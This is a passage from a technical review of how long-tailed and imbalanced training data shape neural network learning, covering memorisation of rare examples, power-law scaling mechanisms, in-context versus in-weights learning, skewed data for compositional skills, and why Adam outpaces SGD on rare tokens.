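| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A network of width 2 uses both dimensions for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although it could learn the rare task if trained on it alone. At width 3, the network also learns the rare task's first feature. In the 32-task experiment, which used Adam, training for up to ten times longer brought no further improvement, so more training did not make up for insufficient width.

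According to this explanation, training a narrow network on common tasks overwrites what it has just learned about a rare task before the next rare example appears. The common tasks still have features left to learn, so their gradients keep changing the shared parameters. A wide network has room for the important common features. Once it has learned them, the common tasks' gradients become weak and leave rare features mostly intact.

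Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a set number of steps, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it with each new batch.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

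Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. They also did better on token pairs they had not seen in training, so the benefit was not only better memorisation. Spacing the examples further apart raised the loss even when their total number stayed the same.

Gradient measurements were also consistent with the interference explanation. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve performance on the task. It averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely between batches, and was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. These measurements cover only one task and a small set of neurons, and a correlation with model size does not prove that interference caused the failures.

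Under this account, the optimiser can still have some effect on rare-class loss. In the experiment with fictional people, a network trained with Muon recalled far more facts about the rarest people than a same-sized network trained with Adam on the same examples. Example counts and model size may therefore limit rare-class performance without determining how close a training run comes to that limit.

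### Memorising examples seen only once

Rare classes have few examples, so a network has to make good use of each one. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this explains why accurate networks fit almost all their training examples, including odd ones that seem useless for classifying new examples.

Feldman divides each class into subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed from different angles. The subpopulation frequencies are also long-tailed, so many subpopulations contribute only one training example. Some of these are so rare that another example will probably never appear. Others have a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the size of the training set, so together they make up a meaningful part of the test data.

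The learner cannot tell from a single example whether that example's subpopulation will appear again. If it ignores all such examples, it will fail on the subpopulations that do reappear. The best strategy is therefore to memorise them all, although many will never be useful.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

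Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in training. The theorem assumes that the learner does not know in advance which subpopulations are common.

For a Zipf distribution with s = 1, 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally likely labels, a guess is right a tenth of the time, and the lowest possible error is about 15%, all of it on subpopulations with no training examples. A learner that does not memorise the single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

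Feldman defines a network as having memorised an example's label if it is much more likely to predict that label when the example is in the training set than when it is not. Memorising a label can improve predictions on similar examples. It can help even when the example might be mislabelled, as long as the given label is still the most likely one.

The argument implies that limits on memorisation harm rare groups most. Such limits include strong regularisation, model compression and differential privacy, which restricts how much any single example can affect the trained model. Feldman cites results showing that differentially private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show how much of the drop came from rare examples.

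Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image datasets and compared those that had seen a given image with those that had not. Removing strongly memorised images from the training set reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number of random images. Some memorised images mainly helped with one or a few very similar test images, as Feldman's account of rare subpopulations predicts.

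The theorem matters most when a learner cannot work out a rare example's label from the rest of the data. Memorising single examples is less useful if the network can handle rare classes using what it learned from common ones.

### Recall of scholarly references

Frequency and model size also predict how well existing language models recall facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real and accurate, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. The study combined the two results into a quality score between 0 and 1.

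For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, and stands in for the topic's frequency in the training data. The curve gives these scores:

| Model size | Topic with 1.2 million works | Topic with 100 works |
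|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in scores. Size alone accounted for 42%, and topic frequency added 18%.

Larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. The median paper that Llama 3.1 referenced correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Rare topics remained difficult even for large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. According to the fitted curve, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic.

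Smith and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data or vary a topic's frequency, so the study shows only a correlation. A topic with few publications also has fewer correct answers, which could lower the score even without poor memory. One of the five researchers co-founded the checking service, but the other four tested it independently and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

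Example counts and model size strongly predict recall, but they are not the only influences on it. The curve leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and models of the same size but with different training differed in quality by up to 0.23. That is more than the gap the curve predicts between the two topics for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Power laws with other causes

Supporters of this view often note that a language model's loss falls as a power law, which is what Zipf-distributed classes would produce. That argument is weak if other mechanisms also produce power laws.

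In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied data from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from a single symbol, and rules replace it with a group of lower-level symbols, then replace each of those in turn until only visible tokens remain. The researchers gave the rules Zipf-distributed frequencies at one level of the grammar and equal frequencies at all other levels.

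They first trained convolutional networks to identify the starting symbol from the finished sequence. After a long initial phase, the error fell with exponent (s − 1)/s, the same as in Hutter's model. This result is stronger than Hutter's because the networks had to generalise to unseen sequences.

For transformers that predicted the last token of a sequence, the exponent did not depend on s. The models improved mainly by using longer contexts, which reveal higher levels of the grammar. In one version, with 32 symbols and eight rules for each, the theory implies that learning each further level takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining excess loss to a quarter. This gives an exponent of 1/3, whether the rules are Zipf-distributed or equally common.

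Cagnetta and colleagues found that rare rules still needed more data than common ones in both tasks, in proportion to how rare they were. Their results therefore support the claim that networks learn rare patterns later, but not the claim that Zipf's law sets the overall rate of improvement in language models. They applied the Zipf distribution to grammar rules, not directly to output tokens, so the finding may not carry over fully to rare classes.

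*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a power law over training time in a model with no Zipf distribution. The model is a single softmax layer with 128 classes, trained to copy the output of another layer with random weights. In the important case, the correct output is peaked, meaning that one class has almost all the probability.

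To match a peaked distribution, the network has to make its scores large. Let β be the typical size of the scores. When β is fairly large but still well below its target:

- the excess loss is proportional to 1/β
- the gradient that increases β is proportional to 1/β², so growth slows down as β rises
- β therefore grows as the cube root of training time t, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3)

Liu and colleagues report that Pythia's training loss also follows this one-third law. Michaud and colleagues had measured much smaller exponents, between 0.037 and 0.06, for the same model family. Fitted exponents depend heavily on how much of the loss a researcher treats as irreducible, so an exponent alone is poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

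Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned the order in which networks learn features in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They trained a simple network to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies followed a power law. When every feature had its own dimension, the network learned common features first. If the features were also equally important, the loss fell with the familiar exponent (s − 1)/s.

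When the features had to share a smaller number of dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, the network learned rare and common features in parallel. The exponent in the middle of training was about 1 regardless of s. Without sharing, it would have been only 0.09 at s = 1.1. The faster progress was temporary, because the shortage of dimensions later limited how low the loss could go.

Language models also have far more tokens and concepts than dimensions, so this result could apply to them. But Chen and colleagues used squared error and a fixed random mapping into the shared dimensions, whereas a language model uses cross-entropy and learns its own mapping. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, language models still learned common facts well before rare ones, so sharing dimensions did not remove the effect of frequency there.

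## The view that skewed data helps learning

Some researchers have found tasks on which a network learns more from skewed data than from uniform data, sometimes even when the test counts every class equally. They usually explain that the network needs a general ability, such as copying a label from the input or linking a name to a fact, before it can handle thousands of rare items. Skewed data can help the network acquire that ability or retain it alongside other knowledge.

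### Answering from context or from memory

In the Omniglot experiments of Chan and colleagues, a transformer can usually label the last character in a sequence either from memory (in-weights learning) or by copying the label of a matching character (in-context learning). Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so both strategies give the same answer, and separate tests are needed to distinguish them. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the in-context test, which offers a choice between two new characters, and almost zero on the in-weights test, which has 12,800 possible classes.

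Chan and colleagues varied the Zipf exponent and kept the network, the number of classes and the share of sequences with a matching character fixed. They averaged accuracy between 400,000 and 500,000 training steps:

- At s = 0, the network was good at in-context learning but had no in-weights learning.
- As s increased, in-context learning declined and in-weights learning of the ten most common classes improved.
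- At s = 1, both were high.
- At s = 3, in-weights learning of the ten most common classes declined again, because three classes made up 97% of the data.

In-context learning was already strong with uniform data, so skew did not create it. It depends on labels being hard to memorise. When there are 12,800 equally common classes, every class is rare, and copying a label from the context is easier than remembering it. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 also strengthened in-context learning, as did giving each class several possible labels or more varied drawings. Skew makes a few classes common enough to memorise, while the many rare classes are still easier to label from the context.

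The architecture matters too. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of parameters as the transformers.

In-weights accuracy on the rare classes, ranked 11 to 12,800, stayed at chance for every exponent. This average could hide some learning near the top of the group, since perfect recall of ranks 11 to 20 would raise it by only 0.08 percentage points, but the network had not memorised most of these classes. A network that knew only the ten most common classes at s = 1 would have an in-weights accuracy of about 29% on a frequency-weighted test and 0.08% on a class-balanced one. Skew helps here by giving one network both abilities, but this benefit does not extend to remembering rare classes.

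### Whether s = 1 is special

Chan and colleagues noted that natural language also has an exponent near 1, but warned that the best exponent might depend on the training set-up. Later experiments support this warning.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, repeated the Omniglot task with exponents of 0, 1 and 2. They found the same trade-off, but at s = 1 both abilities were weaker than their best values at other settings. A 12-layer transformer was better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than a 4-layer one. Enlarging the image encoder almost eliminated in-context learning, perhaps because a more detailed encoding makes each character easier to recognise from memory.

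They then replaced the images with the vectors that Llama language models use to represent tokens, and kept the Zipf exponent s at 1. In-context accuracy fell to chance level, between 49% and 50%, while in-weights accuracy was 97% to 99%. A redesigned network that encodes the context and the query separately reached 65% to 80% in-context accuracy and still had 94% to 97% in-weights accuracy. A Zipf exponent of 1 is therefore not enough to preserve both abilities, and it is not the only way to preserve them.

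In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a different range on a reasoning task. Their networks learned to infer that A outranks C from "A outranks B" and "B outranks C", writing out intermediate steps before answering. The training data contained 100 orderings of the same items, each with its own cue, and their frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with s between 0 and 10. One test covered a familiar ordering without useful context, and another gave the relations between new items in the context.

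As the exponent s increased, accuracy rose on the familiar ordering and fell on the new items, as in the Omniglot experiments. But both stayed high for s between 2 and 4. With only 100 orderings, the most common one makes up about 61% of the data at s = 2 and 92% at s = 4. In the Omniglot data at s = 1, the most common class makes up 10%. The same exponent can produce very different amounts of repetition, depending on the number of classes.

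More skew can even push a network towards using the context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same 64 classes. The network had to work out from four labelled examples which task applied. With uniform data, accuracy rose in three jumps. The network first ignored the context and was right 30% to 40% of the time, then used only the labels in the context (about 75%), and finally used the complete examples (100%). When the classes were more skewed, it tended to skip one or both of the first two stages.

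Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to skew making the classes harder to memorise. This seems to contradict the Omniglot result because the experiments started with different numbers of classes. With 64 equally common classes, each makes up 1.6% of the data and is fairly easy to memorise, so adding skew creates rare classes. If there are 12,800 equally common classes, all are already rare, so skew creates common ones. When the three tasks were skewed instead of the classes, the network first memorised the most frequent task, but for the other tasks it went straight to using the full context.

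In-context learning may also fade as training continues. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used a version of the Omniglot task in which the context always contained the answer. In-context accuracy rose early and then gradually declined as in-weights learning improved. Any balance between the two therefore depends on the length of training as well as the exponent.

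### Learning facts about people

The Omniglot experiments concern which strategy a network uses. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much a network remembers. They trained a 44-million-parameter language model on short biographies of fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer.

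Every training biography was new, with sentences in a random order and wording drawn from a pool of templates. For each person, the researchers reserved some templates for testing, so the model could not succeed by memorising sentences. The test was class-balanced, with all people equally common. Only how often each person appeared in training was skewed. The possible attribute values the model had to predict were equally common.

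Learning had three phases, even when everyone was equally common in training:

1. The model quickly learned the overall frequencies of the attribute values. Guessing from these alone gives a loss of about 6.8 nats per attribute.
2. The loss stayed at that level for a long time. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.
3. The model began to link individual people to their attributes, and the loss fell again.

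During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns it needed to recall facts. To predict a person's birthplace, it has to use the name that appears earlier in the sentence. Until it attends to the name, an error in predicting the birthplace does little to improve how it processes the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training one model, saving its attention patterns at different stages and using them in a second model that started from scratch. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau.

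These attention patterns work for every person in the data, so the model can develop them from a few people who appear often. Skewed data therefore shortens the plateau. But once the model can recall facts, it has to learn each person separately, which takes longest for the people who appear least. A larger exponent therefore shortens the second phase but slows the third.

The table shows the size of the trade-off for 128,000 people and about two million biographies, which is what 16,000 training steps provide. The figures are calculated from the Zipf formula:

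| Exponent s | Biographies of the most common person | Biographies of the median person | Biographies of the rarest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 7,500 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 43,000 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 166,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Zucchet and colleagues tried exponents s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for populations of 4,000 to 256,000 people. The plateau was shortest when s was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. At s = 1 it was longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few most common people.

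The exponent that gave the lowest final loss was higher when the plateau would otherwise take up more of the training time, as it did with more people to learn or fewer training steps. With few people and long training, the plateau hardly matters, and a nearly uniform distribution is best. A skewed training set can therefore give a lower class-balanced loss than a uniform one, mainly when training is short relative to the amount of material.

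The model still learns the rare people more slowly in such a run. In one experiment with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as each of the others, so their biographies made up about 35% of the total. After 16,000 steps, the model recalled the celebrities' attributes confidently and correctly, but its accuracy on the others was about 50%.

### Changing the distribution during training

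If skew helps early and hurts later, the distribution should change during training. Zucchet and colleagues tried a schedule they call a warm-up. The model first trains on a small part of the population and then on the whole population, with everyone included in a stage appearing equally often. The first stage shortens the plateau, and the second gives the remaining people as many appearances as possible.

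Models trained with the schedule stored more facts than those trained uniformly or with the best fixed exponent, particularly when the population was large. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, the model reached 94.9% accuracy. The best warm-up for this setting was long and covered many people, so the researchers checked whether the model was simply benefiting from having fewer people to learn. They trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout, and it recalled 97.7% of those people's attributes, or 63.3% over the full population of 128,000.

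Neither stage of the warm-up uses a Zipf distribution. This suggests that the benefit comes from repeating a manageable number of people early in training, and that a fixed skew is one rough way to do this.

Most of these comparisons used a single run per setting, and the researchers picked the best exponent or warm-up from several options for each case, so the reported advantages may be slightly too large. The facts in the biographies are also independent, so the model can't infer one person's facts from another's, and only the method of recall transfers between people.

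### Combining skills

The strongest results in favour of skew come from tasks that require several steps. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, trained networks to solve such problems without writing out intermediate results. They treated each basic operation as a skill and changed only how often each skill appeared in training, keeping the network, the number of training steps and the test the same. All skills were equally common in the test.

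In the arithmetic task, the network had to evaluate expressions with four operations, each an addition, subtraction or multiplication, on numbers from 1 to 50. The training numbers were either equally common or followed a Zipf distribution with s = 1. The researchers assigned the frequencies at random so that small, easy numbers were not systematically the most common. After 10,000 steps, the 600-million-parameter network answered about 82% of the test questions correctly when trained on skewed data and about 64% when trained on uniform data, averaged over four runs.

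In the state-tracking task, the network reads four rearrangements of five objects, each one of the 120 possible, and must give the final order after applying all four. A four-layer transformer trained on uniform data failed to learn the task in 200,000 steps. With s = 1.5 and frequencies again assigned at random, the same transformer learned it almost perfectly.

The rare rearrangements must have benefited too. At s = 1.5, the 24 rarest make up about 0.9% of the training draws, and about 3.5% of training problems include at least one of them. In the uniform test, 59% of problems include at least one, so a network that failed on these rearrangements could not come close to a perfect score. Problems made up entirely of the 24 rarest should appear less than once, on average, in the roughly 51 million training problems. The network has seen hardly any of these combinations, so it must be combining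 what it has learned about each rearrangement.

Skew also sped up learning on two tasks written in ordinary English. The first involved 50 people connected by 20 kinds of relation, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?" The relations were skewed, and each question combined three of them. The second consisted of artificial school mathematics problems with two to eight operations, in which the numbers were skewed.

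### Why unequal frequencies help

Wang, Dang and colleagues explain these results with a simplified task. Each of K skills has a hidden value c_i of either +1 or −1. A problem lists m skills, and the correct answer is the product of their hidden values. The learner keeps an estimate w_i of each hidden value, multiplies the estimates for the listed skills, and trains on squared error.

If one estimate is wrong, the product is wrong, but the error alone doesn't reveal which estimate caused it. When all the estimates are random, the learner gets almost no information about any single skill. The mathematics makes this precise. Let π_i be the frequency of skill i, and define

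- A = π_1 w_1 c_1 + π_2 w_2 c_2 + … + π_K w_K c_K
- B = π_1 w_1² + π_2 w_2² + … + π_K w_K²

A measures how well the estimates agree with the hidden values, weighted by frequency, and B measures the size of the estimates. The average loss is ½(1 − 2A^m + B^m), and a step of gradient descent of size η changes the estimate for skill j by

ηmπ_j (A^(m−1) c_j − B^(m−1) w_j)

The first term in the brackets pulls the estimate towards its hidden value, and the second shrinks it towards zero. The strength of the first term depends on A^(m−1), which is tiny if A is small.

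With uniform frequencies, the random starting estimates mostly cancel, so A is proportional to 1/√K. With a steep Zipf distribution, a few common skills dominate the sum, so the estimates cancel much less. For example, with 1,000 skills, four per problem and s = 1.5, A typically starts about 14 times as large as with uniform frequencies, which makes A³ about 2,500 times as large.

The rarest skill is about 81 times less frequent than in uniform data, but its initial pull, which is proportional to π_j A³, is about 31 times as strong. With only two skills per problem, the pull depends on A instead of A³, and the rarest skill's pull is about a sixth as strong as under uniform data. On this account, skew helps rare skills only when problems combine enough skills.

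Learning then proceeds in three stages. First, the common skills give the learner enough signal to leave the flat region around its starting point. Second, learning these skills raises A, which strengthens the signal for all the others. In the example, the ten most common skills alone would bring A to about 0.78 and A³ to about 0.48. In uniform data, ten known skills would add only 0.01 to A. In the third stage, every skill has a strong signal, but the rare ones improve slowly because they seldom appear.

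The state-tracking network's loss also hardly changed near the starting point with uniform data but sloped clearly downward with skewed data. After the network had learned the common rearrangements, the researchers measured the gradient on problems with one rare rearrangement. The gradient was much larger when the other three rearrangements were among the most common than when they were of medium frequency. Knowing the common skills seemed to make the rare ones easier to learn.

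*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect with only two skills. In all five runs, models trained on a constant 15:85 mixture of two copying tasks learned rules that worked on new examples. The paper attributes this to the models learning one task before the other, as if they had followed a planned curriculum.

### How far the proof reaches

Wang, Dang and colleagues proved that a broad class of gradient-based methods needs at least about K^(m/2) examples to learn the simplified task from uniform data, unless it uses an enormous amount of computation. When the data follow a Zipf distribution with exponent s above 1, gradient descent needs about K^(2s) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 skills (K), eight skills per problem (m) and s = 1.5, these formulas give about 10^12 examples for uniform data and 10^9 for skewed data.

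The second figure is lower only if m is greater than 4s, and the proof requires s to be above 1, so it does not establish an advantage for problems with four skills, such as those in the arithmetic and state-tracking experiments. The proof also gives the learner on skewed data a head start, because that learner already multiplies its estimates together and only has to find the hidden values. A transformer must also learn how to combine the skills.

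### Where the benefit stops

In the state-tracking experiments, the exponent s had to fall within a certain range. With the rearrangements ranked in numerical order, training failed at s = 0.5 and 0.75 and succeeded at 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The steepest distribution gave the fastest early progress but had fallen behind on the rarest rearrangements by the end of training.

Learning was somewhat faster when the rearrangements were ranked in numerical order than in random order, and with a random order s = 1 was apparently no longer enough. Numerical order makes the rearrangement that leaves everything in place the most common, and may make other simple ones common too. Skew still helped with random and reversed orders, so the benefit doesn't depend on the easiest skills being the most common.

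A smooth distribution also worked better than a coarse one. When the researchers divided the 120 rearrangements into groups with Zipf-distributed frequencies and made the members of each group equally common, learning was slower with fewer groups. In the biographies, by contrast, switching between two uniform distributions beat a fixed Zipf distribution. The tasks may need different kinds of repetition, but Wang, Dang and colleagues did not test a schedule that ends with uniform data, which could speed up the slow last stage. They did combine skew with a curriculum that moved from one-step to four-step problems. Under this curriculum, uniform training still stalled at times, but skewed training stalled much less.

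These tasks are all artificial, and the skew is in the numbers, rearrangements or relations in the question, so the results may not apply to rare output classes. Wang, Dang and colleagues leave open whether reweighting real text towards a power law would improve a language model's ability to combine skills. Since real text is already skewed, their results are better evidence against making it uniform than for skewing it further.

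## Does imbalance explain Adam's advantage over SGD?

Kunstner and colleagues showed that class imbalance can make SGD fall behind Adam, most of all on rare classes. Later studies varied the data, network and batch size to test when this explanation holds. Separate studies have examined whether Adam learns rare classes as well as its faster progress suggests.

### Gaps without imbalance, and imbalance without gaps

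Zhang and colleagues compared the two optimisers on text, images, the human genome and molecules. An optimiser can look bad because the experimenter chose poor settings, so they tuned learning rate and momentum jointly for each optimiser and compared the best runs. The table gives some of their results on the training data:

| Task and network | Class frequencies | Batch size | SGD's final loss compared with Adam's |
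|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, one letter per token; transformer | Nearly uniform, 5 classes | 256 | About 11% higher |
| Property of a molecule; graph transformer | No classes | 1,024 | About 20% higher |
| Web text; transformer | Close to Zipf, 50,257 classes | 1,024 | About 8% higher |
| Heavy-Tailed ImageNet; modernised vision transformer | Zipf, 1,000 classes | 1,024 | About 3% higher |
| ImageNet-21K; vision transformer | Close to Zipf, 19,167 classes | 256 | About 12% lower |

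On the genome, SGD's loss was 0.127 nats higher than Adam's. The percentage difference implies final losses of about 1.15 nats for Adam and 1.28 for SGD. An even guess among the four letters gives 1.39, so the gap is large compared with either network's improvement over guessing. In the molecule task the network predicts a number, so there are no classes and no class imbalance.

Imbalance might still matter in a looser sense, since Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the rules and features a network has to learn may also have heavy-tailed frequencies. The genome may contain hidden skew of this kind, because its six-letter blocks are much less evenly distributed than its single letters. No experiment has yet linked such skew to Adam's advantage over SGD.

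Zhang and colleagues reproduced a clear gap of 0.183 nats between Adam and SGD on Heavy-Tailed ImageNet, using the older vision transformer from Kunstner and colleagues' original experiment. They then updated the network, changing its activation function and first layer among other things, and added gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. The gap fell to 0.012 nats on the same images. SGD was ahead for most of the run, so it had not just caught up late in training. They made these changes together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. They also did not report a balanced control for the updated network.

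Small design choices also had a large effect on the gap between SGD and Adam on ImageNet-21K, even though the class frequencies stayed the same. With a standard ResNet-50, SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation cut SGD's lead to 7%, and a smoother activation function eliminated it. A third change, to convolutions that process each channel separately, left SGD's loss 12% higher than Adam's.

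These results show that Adam can have an advantage over SGD without class imbalance, and that heavy-tailed imbalance does not always produce one. Kunstner and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and their comparisons with balanced data remain valid for the networks they trained. Zhang and colleagues also report only losses averaged over all classes, so the gap between Adam and SGD could look small even if SGD learned rare classes more slowly, provided it did better on common ones.

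### The effect of batch size

On most of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that SGD reached a lower loss than Adam with small batches and a higher loss with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the network, and was largest for ImageNet-21K. Exceptions included single genome letters, where Adam was ahead even with one sequence per batch, and ResNet-50, which still did better with SGD at a batch size of 65,536.

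In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of either 64 or 1,024 sequences, and compared SGD with Adam on ten groups of tokens divided by frequency. With the large batch, SGD did worse than Adam in every group, and the gap was largest for rare tokens, as Kunstner and colleagues had found. With the small batch, the gap was no longer larger for rare tokens, although the text was equally skewed. SGD overtook Adam in a model with a billion parameters and 16 sequences per batch.

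Their explanation uses sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is a tenth as large as the typical noise from one example. With one example per batch, the measured gradient has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Sign descent then takes 54 steps forward for every 46 back, so its average progress is 8% of a full step. Average progress rises to 31% with 16 examples per batch and to almost 100% with 1,024. Larger batches therefore help sign descent make more progress per step, but they don't change SGD's average progress per step, because the noise in its gradient averages to zero.

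The number of steps also matters. For a fixed amount of text, a batch size of 1,024 allows a sixteenth as many steps as a batch size of 64. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD improved greatly at larger batch sizes when they gave it more steps. This fits the view that SGD learns rare classes slowly but can still learn them.

Class frequencies may also help determine whether a crossover occurs. Zhang and colleagues compared theoretical error bounds for sign descent and for SGD with normalised steps. Which bound is better depends on r, which in a simple quadratic problem is the sum of the curvatures of all d parameters divided by the largest curvature. If r is above d^(1/3), SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If r is below d^(1/3), sign descent has the better bound, either at every batch size or only once batches are large enough.

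In the quadratic example of Kunstner and colleagues, each parameter's curvature is a class frequency, so r equals 1/π_1. With 1,000 classes, the cut-off is 10. Under Zipf's law with s = 1, r is about 7.5, which is below the cut-off and permits an advantage for sign descent, whereas equal class sizes give an r of 1,000 and rule it out. The bounds ignore numerical constants, so 7.5 and 10 are too close for a firm prediction, but the example shows how imbalance and batch size could jointly affect whether sign descent has an advantage.

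### Common tokens limit SGD's step size

Other evidence supports a central part of the optimiser explanation, that common classes prevent SGD from taking steps large enough for everything else. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the output-layer weights of frequent tokens had much larger gradients than those of rare tokens. Theory predicts that, early in training, the squared size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to the token's frequency.

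They also saw sudden spikes in the gradients of whole layers. To control both problems, they limited the update to each layer and, in the output layer, the momentum for each token. The table shows the results for a 130-million-parameter model with batches of about 500,000 tokens:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.003 | 3.11 |
| SGD | 0.5 | 5.07 |
| SGD with layer limits | 0.5 | 5.06 |
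| SGD with token limits | 1 | 4.52 |
| SGD with both limits | 100 | 3.24 |

With both limits, SGD could use a learning rate 200 times as high. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the two limits reduced SGD's excess loss over Adam from 57.47% to 2.26%. For 98% of training in the smaller model, the token limit affected fewer than 100 of the 32,000 tokens. SGD came close to Adam without any boost for rare tokens, once a few large gradients no longer kept the learning rate low.

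This matches the quadratic example, in which the most common class sets the largest safe step. It only partly supports the imbalance explanation, because the layer limits were also necessary and the spikes they control have no established link to class frequency. Glentis and colleagues compared the optimisers on overall loss, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from rare tokens. Their ordinary SGD was also a weak baseline, with momentum fixed at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues tuned momentum and clipped gradients, and found a gap of only 8% on web text, though their model and batches were smaller.

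Zhang and colleagues also trained some layers of a language model with Adam and the rest with SGD. Using Adam only for the output layer removed 69% of the gap between the two optimisers. Using it only for the input embeddings, which store a vector for each token, removed 33%, and using it only for the normalisation layers removed 11%. Adam therefore helps most in layers with separate parameters for each token, where token frequency has the most direct effect.

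### Adam's bias against rare tokens

Faster progress does not guarantee that the final probabilities are accurate. Kar (2026) argues in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that Adam can settle on probabilities that are too low for rare tokens, no matter how long training lasts.

As in the softmax proof described earlier, the model ignores its input and has one score per token. Token i has frequency q_i and predicted probability p_i, and each batch contains B tokens. The gradient for the token's score is p_i when the token is absent from a batch and p_i − 1/B when it appears once. Under SGD, the many small decreases in the score and the few large increases cancel on average when p_i equals q_i.

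Adam divides each push by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. At every step, v becomes β2 v + (1 − β2)g², so it mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − β2) steps, which is 20 steps for β2 = 0.95 and 1,000 for β2 = 0.999. When a rare token appears, v jumps, and Adam divides the upward push by a large number. v then decays until the token appears again, so Adam divides the downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. At p_i = q_i, the downward pushes outweigh the upward one, so the token's probability keeps falling until the pushes balance.

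The size of the bias depends on how long the token is absent compared with the memory of v:

κ = (1 − β2) / (q_i B)

If the token appears at regular intervals of N steps, then N = 1/(q_i B). For large N, √v shrinks by a factor of e^(κ/2) between appearances. In units where the upward push is 1/B, the downward pushes then add up to N p_i × 2(e^(κ/2) − 1)/κ. Setting the two equal gives

p_i / q_i = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

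The ratio of the token's predicted probability to its true frequency is 77.1% at κ = 1 and 3.4% at κ = 10. The lower ratio adds about 3.4 nats to the loss each time the token occurs. The learning rate cancels out, so lowering it does not remove the bias. With a batch size of 64 and β2 = 0.95, the rarest class in the 1,000-class example has a κ of about 5.8 and a ratio of 17%. Raising β2 to 0.999 increases the ratio to 97%.

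Kar proved this result for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, and found that Adam behaved almost identically in simulation. When κ is large, the bias is worse for real tokens because they arrive at irregular intervals, and the downward push grows rapidly during an unusually long absence. In a test with 5,000 tokens and s = 1.2, the learned probabilities under RMSProp for tokens with κ near 5 were about 3% of their true frequency, while the formula gives 22%. For κ between about 0.2 and 1, the probabilities were slightly too high.

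Kar then trained a small language model on artificial text with known next-token probabilities. The table shows the typical ratio of predicted to actual frequency for tokens expected less than once in 20 batches. It also gives the divergence from the true distribution, a measure of overall error that is zero for a perfect model:

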